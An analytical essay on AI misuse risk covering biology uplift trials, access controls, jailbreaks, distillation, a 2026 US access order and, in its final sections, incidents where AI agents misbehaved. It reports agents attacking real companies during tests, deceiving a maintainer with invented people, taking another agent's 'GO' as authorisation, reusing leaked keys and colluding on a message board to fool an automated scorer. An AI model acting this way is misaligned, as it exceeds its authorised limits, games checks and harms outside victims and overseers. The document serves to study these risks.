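People often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI makes a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol, which is roughly true only if very few succeed without it. Researchers make the same mistake. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology questions, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about three and a half times as high.

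AI still had a large effect. On one set of virology questions, novices with AI averaged 0.277, against 0.051 for those with only the internet. The trial had 57 novices, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies. Together with AISI's result, the trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 greatly improved untrained people's performance on computer-based biology tasks. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, however, people with GPT-4, an earlier model, did only slightly better than people with the internet alone.

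### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI also helps novices with the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

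The participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which laboratory materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered their main outcome, completing all three core tasks, in advance so that they couldn't pick the most striking result afterwards.

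Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.759). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters expected 27 percent of people to succeed with AI and 12 percent without it.

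The AI group seemed to do better on the smaller steps. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55.3 percent succeeded (p = 0.059). More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Using one statistical model for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the registered outcome.

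### What a null result can rule out

As with the forecasting contests, a high p-value doesn't prove there is no difference. Suppose a trial has five people in each group. If three succeed with AI and none without, the p-value is 0.08, and the researchers would have to report no significant effect. A pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was about that size, with ten people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The results favoured the AI group, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

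Active Site's trial was far larger, but it had a similar problem because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, which called for about 75 people per group. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the baseline they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. By the formula above, the trial would have needed about 440 people per group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

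The trial provides some evidence against a large effect. For the main outcome, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely. A fivefold increase lies well outside that interval. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore expresses some confidence that there was no large effect, but does not rule out a modest one.

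Vaccaro and colleagues recommend formalizing this reasoning with an equivalence test. Before the trial, the researchers decide how large an effect they could tolerate. Afterwards, they may call the system safe in this respect only if the results rule out anything larger. Active Site's result would pass with a fivefold limit but fail with a twofold one. People would then argue about how much extra risk is acceptable, which is better than arguing about what "no significant difference" means.

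### How both results can be true

AISI's participants only had to write instructions, whereas Active Site's had to produce something that worked. Suppose 10 percent of novices can write a feasible protocol without AI and 34 percent can with it, and that one in ten of those with a feasible protocol can carry it out. AI then more than triples the overall success rate, from 1 to 3.4 percent. But two groups of 75 would produce, on average, about one success without AI and two or three with it. Even a result of zero against three would not be statistically significant (p = 0.12). A trial that counts only finished work can therefore miss a real improvement in planning.

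Many people attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and is hard to convey in writing. The trial offers some support for this, since participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what careful work looks like. But Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers very different skills. By their estimate, a person can learn basic hand techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports their view too, since more than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. A determined attacker could also practise for longer than eight weeks.

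Wrong advice was another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. One of the core tasks begins with choosing pieces of DNA, which a person can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21 percent) finished the task. Poor hands-on skill doesn't fully explain that low rate, because many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could work, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent. The people who got the first part right may have been more careful than the rest, in which case 41 percent is too high for the whole group. Even so, better answers from the AI would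 have given more people a chance of finishing.

The null result is less reassuring about current systems because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A lack of tacit knowledge would remain a barrier however accurate the advice became. AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at difficult laboratory work with an AI model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no such link, and the one AISI reports may arise because determined people both ask more questions and work harder. Measuring uplift also requires knowing how often similar people succeed without AI.

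### What the trials leave out

Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, and split the work into separate tasks. A real novice would have to obtain everything and join the steps together, which would lower his chance of success, so the trial is a poor guide to how many novices would succeed. The trial could also understate how much AI helps novices, because 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the AI to examine, and a user who had learned to get more out of the models might have done better.

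The trial also didn't directly measure uplift for experts, who can already do more of the steps without help. In a commentary for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers argues that researchers should start testing new designs for studies of expert uplift now. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when a team is trying to invent something than when a novice is following an established method. Until trials with experts exist, an assessor shouldn't take a small uplift for novices as evidence of a small uplift for a trained biologist, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

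Trials are also slow. Active Site's cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary tests. But there are few trials to learn from, and Active Site's suggests that test scores can be a poor guide. OpenAI's o3, one of the models the participants used, had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on written questions in their own specialties, yet access to it and rival models made no significant difference to how many participants finished the work.

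METR's commentary proposes running thorough trials about twice a year, with cheaper tests for the models released in between. If a trial revealed an unexpected danger, the developer would strengthen the safeguards on a model already in use. This works only if the developer still controls the model after release, so an open-weight model would need its thorough trial before release.

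## How the danger changes when hostile people gain access

Two models can have the same abilities and still pose very different dangers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on June 9, 2026, share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic made it available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer networks.

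### Four kinds of access

How much harm a hostile person can do with a model depends partly on how much control its developer keeps. The table lists four kinds of access, from the most control to the least:

| Kind of access | What the developer can see | What it can limit | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded account | Requests and answers, if it keeps records | Who signs up, how much they use and what the model helps with | The account or the whole model |
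| Account with safeguards defeated | The same, though it may not recognise the misuse | Little until it notices, then it can add safeguards | The account or the whole model |
| Distilled copy | The requests used to make the copy, but not what people do with it | Further copying | Nothing already copied |
| Open or stolen weights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

When a criminal uses an AI system through an account with safeguards, the requests go to computers that the developer runs. The developer can check requests and answers with a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks harmful ones, and can ask the user for proof of identity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards.

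Getting past a model's safeguards is called jailbreaking. A "universal" jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours rather than a single one. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic thinks someone probably will eventually. The attacker would still depend on Anthropic's computers, so the company could block the jailbreak once it noticed.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer of the stronger model may notice the huge number of requests this takes, but can't monitor or recall the resulting copy, which may have none of the original's safeguards.

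Anyone who has a model's weights has the model itself and can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. They can then pass the altered copy on, so only one person needs to know how to do this. The main limits left are the person's own abilities and the cost of running the model. If the developer published the weights, defenders have them too and know that attackers do, but after a theft, defenders may never learn that an attacker has the model.

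The table is ordered by how much control the developer has, not by how much power the attacker has. For example, a criminal who bypasses the strongest model's safeguards for a week may do more damage than one who keeps a copy of a weak model for years.

### Describing the attacker

Developers often describe the people they worry about as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* compares the safety policies of 12 developers and finds that several don't describe an attacker. One of the more concrete policies, from the company Magic, describes someone who is as capable as a talented computer science undergraduate and has three months and $1 million worth of computing. Testers can use that description to decide whom to recruit and what to give them, which they couldn't do with a term like "low-skilled".

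The taxonomy replaces such labels with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. It is meant mainly for developers of open-weight models, who can't correct a misjudgement after release. The table shows the tiers for three actors. The first two profiles come from the taxonomy, while the state agency's is an illustration based on the taxonomy's definitions.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group | State intelligence agency |
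|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | 2 of 5: runs models independently | 3 of 5: builds software around models | 4 or 5 of 5: alters weights or makes new advances |
| Knowledge of the field | 3 of 5: some specific expertise | 2 of 5: knows the concepts | 5 of 5: mastery |
| Organisation | 1 of 5: works alone | 2 of 5: a few people with an informal leader | 5 of 5: a lasting institution |
| Equipment | 2 of 4: a shared university laboratory | 3 of 4: dedicated systems | 4 of 4: large permanent facilities |
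| Money | 1 of 5: under $1,000 | 3 of 5: $50,000 to $1 million | 5 of 5: over $10 million |
| Time | 4 of 5: one to six months | 2 of 5: one day to a week | 5 of 5: over six months |

The researcher and the gang could both be called "moderately capable", but they need different help. The researcher has trained in microbiology, so a model that only explains the subject adds little. A test for the researcher's case should use trained biologists and measure how much the model helps them plan. The gang knows little about its targets, so a test for its case should measure whether the model speeds up research on those targets.

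Two of the published placements don't match their descriptions. The researcher has hardly used AI beyond ordinary chatbots, which fits the lowest skill tier, but his profile puts him in the tier for people who run their own models. The gang rents its equipment but is placed in the tier for attackers who own theirs. The researcher's tier matters because it determines whether he could use open weights without help or would depend on an account that a developer can close.

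Terrorist attacks often require little money. The taxonomy cites a study of 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. By contrast, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. A model that makes cheap attacks more likely to succeed is therefore useful to many more people than one that helps only with expensive programmes.

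None of the six attributes covers what an actor wants. The taxonomy can precisely describe a dangerous graduate researcher, but it can't show how many such people exist or whether any of them would use AI.

### What Anthropic's misuse cases show

The companies that run the models provide some evidence of who uses AI to cause harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state spies, criminals, sellers of spyware and individuals with political motives.

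One French-speaking activist, working alone, used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist ran the attacks for a month on stolen API keys, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate customers. API keys are codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense.

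A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and rebuilt the software if it was detected. The activist had far less money and organisation than a state, but also ran a long campaign against many victims. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack from its sophistication.

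In a separate analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that high-risk users were distinguished from low-risk ones by orchestration, or how well they organised the AI's work, and no longer by technical skill. Orchestration corresponds roughly to the taxonomy's third tier of skill with AI, which includes the criminal gang.

The September cases can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had caught, and it doesn't know how many it missed. It tried to judge how much AI increased each actor's speed, scale and depth, but it had no comparison group. Apart from one case of distillation, it found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have escaped notice or found weaker models good enough.

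In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. A safeguard on one model therefore protects less when a similar model without it is available.

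The second case was more encouraging. A researcher planning experiments on avian influenza exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to two weaker ones. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. It does not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases meant to cause harm, and the same research could help make vaccines. A classifier often can't determine from a request alone how the answer will be used.

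### Distilled copies

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy.

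In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers, five of which the agencies also named. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, ran the largest campaign in the report. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly three million a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to another.

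China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output (AsiaOne, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*). There is little doubt that the practice exists, but the two governments disagree about its scale and whether it is wrong.

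An assessor needs to know how much of the original's ability a copy has, whether or not the copying was legal. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes an April memorandum in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that copies fall short of the originals but that their makers can remove the safeguards. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning carrying over from one field to another. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so independent tests of this claim would be valuable.

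Safeguards on a model can still limit what others copy from it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards it judged to be weaker. If a developer protects only its newest model, others may therefore be able to copy much of the same ability from an older one.

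### How long a capability stays scarce

Restricting access keeps a capability scarce only until someone offers a similar one without restrictions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long that takes for hacking skills. The institute gave open-weight and closed models the same tests, then compared the release dates of models that did about equally well.

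The best open-weight model the institute tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the institute's simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

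The four-month figure rests on more evidence, because AISI has only a few simulated networks. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. These models were also cheaper to use. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

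By AISI's estimate, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it grows 1.8-fold in four months and 2.8-fold in seven. If open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, an attacker limited to open-weight models could complete tasks roughly a third to just over half as long as the closed models could. A defender with access to the closed models therefore has an advantage, but not a large one.

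The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a rough deadline for repairs. Mythos Preview, the closed model whose cyber skills jumped far ahead of the trend, dates from April 2026. If the same lag applied, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November. AISI cautions that its results, which cover only cyber skills, don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. A thief who took the weights could also use the model that same day, without waiting for an open-weight model to catch up.

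### Counting the hostile users

A simple calculation shows why restricting access can greatly reduce danger. Suppose a model has a million users, and one in 100,000, or ten people in total, wants to cause a disaster with it. If each independently has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent.

If the developer admits only a thousand users, with the same proportion of hostile people, there is about a 1 percent chance that the group includes one. That person would have a 1 percent chance of success, so the yearly risk is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. Stronger safeguards can also reduce the risk. If the million users stay but each hostile person's chance of success falls to 0.1 percent, the total risk falls to about 1 percent.

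These results hold only if hostile people are as rare in the small group as in the large one, but hostile people may try much harder than others to get in. If just one of the thousand is hostile, the risk is 1 percent, a hundred times the first estimate. Attackers may also learn from each other. If one of the ten publishes a jailbreak, the other nine become more likely to succeed.

Limiting the number of users no longer keeps the risk low if a capable state has stolen the weights. Suppose such a state wants to cause the same disaster and has a 30 percent chance of succeeding within a year, which is about the risk that 3.5 million ordinary users would pose. With a million ordinary users as well, the total risk is 1 − 0.904 × 0.7, or about 37 percent. Cutting the number of ordinary users to a thousand lowers it only to about 30 percent.

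In the original calculation, hostile users are a small fraction of all users, and each has a small chance of success. A state that steals a model, by contrast, has chosen it for a purpose. It can remove the safeguards, run as many copies as its computers allow and try again after each failure. Most states would not want to cause a disaster that might bring retaliation, so an assessor needs to estimate each capable state's aims separately. Better protection of the weights reduces this part of the risk, and the number of accounts has almost no effect on it.

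### The order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government tried to reduce the danger from the models by controlling who could use them. It ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

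A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export-control law as the most likely basis. The department often uses that law to tell companies privately that they need a licence for certain exports, such as chips bound for particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used the law so broadly.

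Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that this was a narrow jailbreak that had revealed only minor flaws, and that other public models could find those flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model for that reason would stop almost all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

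This comparison with a baseline is a good answer to the Amazon report, because an attacker would gain nothing from a jailbreak that reveals only what weaker models already offer. It is a poorer answer to the general worry, because a different jailbreak might unlock much more and Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the result of its own tests.

The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Fortune (2026) reports that on June 26 the government allowed the company to release Mythos 5 to what the Commerce letter called "certain trusted partners". According to Bove, these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had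 agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on its models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the restrictions.

Who uses a model affects its danger, but nationality is a poor guide to who is hostile. The order as written would have shut out a hospital technician in Toronto while letting an American criminal keep his account. It might not have stopped foreign spies either, because someone using an American customer's stolen API key appears to be that customer. The government may have had intelligence about a particular country that it couldn't publish, but that would have justified a narrower order. The stated worry was a gap in the safeguards, and a new safeguard did more to address it than anything the government learned about foreign users.

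### Vetted defenders and open weights

When Mythos 5 partially returned, access depended on whether the government and Anthropic trusted a particular organisation, which was a more informative test. Anthropic had already chosen the model's first users this way through Project Glasswing, its programme for companies that defend important software. Vetted defenders can use the abilities that Fable's safeguards block. Anthropic's September report recommends the same approach for advanced biology, because a classifier can't reliably tell a vaccine researcher from someone making a virus more dangerous. Checks on accounts and institutions would give the developer information that the request doesn't contain.

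Sharing a powerful model with vetted organisations also creates new targets, because each one gives thieves another possible way in. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days in search of a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the security of the weakest partner still matters as much as its intentions.

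Supporters of open-weight models argue that vetting leaves out some defenders. A large software company can join Project Glasswing, but a small hospital in a poor country probably can't. It could download an open-weight model, adapt it to its own network and run it without sending patients' data to anyone. AISI adds that a provider can't change or withdraw such a model once users depend on it, and that some safety research requires the weights. Supporters also argue that when many researchers can examine a model, they find more of its flaws and more ways to defend against it.

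The strength of that argument depends on whether defenders can use the model as well as attackers can. The threat-actor taxonomy cites an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. If the small hospital has no one to install the repairs, the open model helps the criminal more than it helps the hospital.

Vetted access can also come before open access. Vetted defenders could use a model to find and repair flaws in widely used software before an equally capable open-weight model appears. On AISI's estimate, they would have four to seven months. The small hospital would benefit too if it installed the repairs. This approach suits cyber defence better than biology, where people can't be protected by a software update and producing a vaccine may take longer.

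### When the lawful holder is the danger

Vetting is meant to stop outsiders, but some people already have lawful access to the most powerful models. An engineer who works with a model's weights does not need to defeat safeguards or steal an account. The research organisation RAND ranks attackers who might steal weights in five levels, and the summary of its taxonomy puts insiders at the same level as cybercrime syndicates. A developer can reduce this danger by requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights and keeping records that neither can change. Excluding all foreign employees, as the June order did, would remove many loyal engineers without stopping a disloyal American.

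A company's leaders may misuse what they control. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers to train their own models. One request that DeepSeek passed on contained working passwords for a Russian government database. If the accusation is true, the threat to these customers came from a lawful supplier with whom they had ordinary accounts. They could have avoided it by running open-weight models on their own machines. The developers of the strongest models have an even greater advantage over outsiders, because they can use a model before its release and without its safeguards.

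Governments have the most power to do harm within the law, or to change the law when it gets in the way. Anthropic describes a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the subscriber had that check removed from the part of the system that writes a file on any chosen phone number. Anthropic closed the account, which stopped further development with Claude but not the surveillance, because the system runs on local models.

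Claude did most of the engineering for one person, so the project didn't need a team of programmers, any of whom might have refused or told a journalist. Refusals have also stopped leaders who tried to ignore election results, because they needed officials, police and soldiers to obey. If AI systems could do enough of those people's work, such leaders would need fewer people to cooperate.

Companies and governments can restrain each other. Bove reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". People who fear abuse by the government may be glad that a company can refuse, while others may object that a private company should not decide what an elected government can do.

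If a model has only a thousand users but they all work for one government, the risk depends mainly on what that government's leaders want. The calculation with a million users doesn't account for this, so it makes a thousand users look far safer than a million. Restricting the model also takes it away from the journalists, courts and opposition parties that might use it to discover an abuse. For a lawful holder, an assessor therefore has to ask who can inspect its use of the model, who can refuse its orders and who can cut off its access. Anthropic could cut off the consultant in Bamako, but not the intelligence service that already had the finished system.

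## How the danger changes when the hostile party is an AI agent

An assessor can ask what a criminal gang, an intelligence service or a consultant in Bamako wants. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations although nobody had asked them to. The agents already ran on a powerful model, so nobody had to steal access to one first.

Suppose a hospital discovers that an AI agent has copied its patients' files. The agent may have broken in to pass a test set by its own developer. It may have belonged to a gang and broken in with help from a more powerful model, on which it had an account. It may have been the hospital's own repair agent, following instructions hidden in an email. Or several agents with separate, harmless jobs may have shared information and copied the files together, though none would have done so alone.

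The hospital loses the same files each time, but the remedies differ. Closing an account stops the gang's agent and does nothing about the hidden instructions. An assessor therefore has to keep the cases apart and ask who, if anyone, intended the harm:

| What happened | Who intends the harm | Main evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts against its operators' wishes | No person | Claude models that attacked real targets during tests |
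| Someone else's agent uses the system | The agent's owner, or nobody if the owner has lost control of it | Criminals' and spies' agents; agents that used other people's accounts |
| Planted instructions turn a trusted agent | Whoever planted them, which may be another agent | Attempts during a British test; agents that took orders from one another |
| A group does what no member would do alone | Possibly nobody | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face |

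One incident can belong in more than one row. Anthropic (2025) drew part of this distinction in an earlier risk report. The report covered harm caused largely by a model's own actions and left out harm in which people's intentions play a central role.

### Claude models that attacked real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. It reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Each model had been instructed to find secret information on a fictional company's network and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

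In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked that instead. It took passwords and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, and it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's passwords to go further into its network. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the attacks.

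No person intended any of this. Anthropic at first thought that the models hadn't really misbehaved either, because in their reasoning they kept describing the internet as part of the simulation. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Anthropic changed its mind after a longer investigation. It reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model were also much more likely to recognise a real system when shown single results from the incident without the preceding context. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favoured whatever conclusion let the model continue. It also found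 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a similar test in January 2026.

The researchers found that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model kept going in most reruns, although its original decision to stop had looked like good judgment.

### Mythos 5 in the British test

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models in July 2026, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain what happened.

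In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warns that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, faulty instructions led it to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

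### When one agent lends another its access

The user of a powerful system may itself be an agent, and the system may do exactly what that agent asks. If a gang runs the agent, the intent is the gang's, as with the Russian-linked group whose agents rebuilt their malware whenever security products detected it. An assessor can treat this as faster human misuse. OpenAI expects more such misuse and warns that attackers will deliberately build groups of agents more sophisticated than its own.

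Intent is harder to judge when the owner doesn't know what the agent is doing. OpenAI's agents found other people's passwords exposed on the internet and used them to enter those people's accounts on various services. A service that checks only the password would have treated the agent as the customer. Tracing the agent to its owner would have led to a research laboratory that didn't want its agents to do this.

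Access can also pass from agent to agent without a person granting it. During the AISI test, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and regained administrator access to an internal system. Vetting a customer therefore isn't enough if the customer's agent can leave accounts or keys where another agent will find them.

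### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

An agent that reads emails, web pages or code can come across text that someone wrote to control it. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The hostile intent belongs to the person who planted the text, and the agent's only fault may be that it can't tell its employer's orders from a stranger's. A hospital could choose a well-behaved repair agent, give it only the access it needs for repairs, and still lose its files this way.

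The incidents of 2026 offer only limited evidence about this danger. The AISI agent, itself an AI, planted instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to pick them up. AISI traced no harm to these attempts.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a clearer example of an agent accepting orders from a source with no authority. One agent hesitated before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. An outsider able to post in the same place might have achieved the same. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. An assessor could test whether that works by planting harmless orders in the material an agent reads and counting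 how many it obeys.

### The message board at OpenAI

The best evidence on groups of agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers work at METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote.

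In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. Each was supposed to work alone. Many exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on those discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

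Agents searched Hugging Face for a petty reason: they mainly wanted clues about how to fool an automated scorer. They had worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises without solving them, but they expected the scorer to check their method. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

The mistake harmed Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied some private data into public files. In a separate attack, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

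Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a long time. Agents divided up the work, and one sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own chances of passing, something a lone agent would have had no reason to do.

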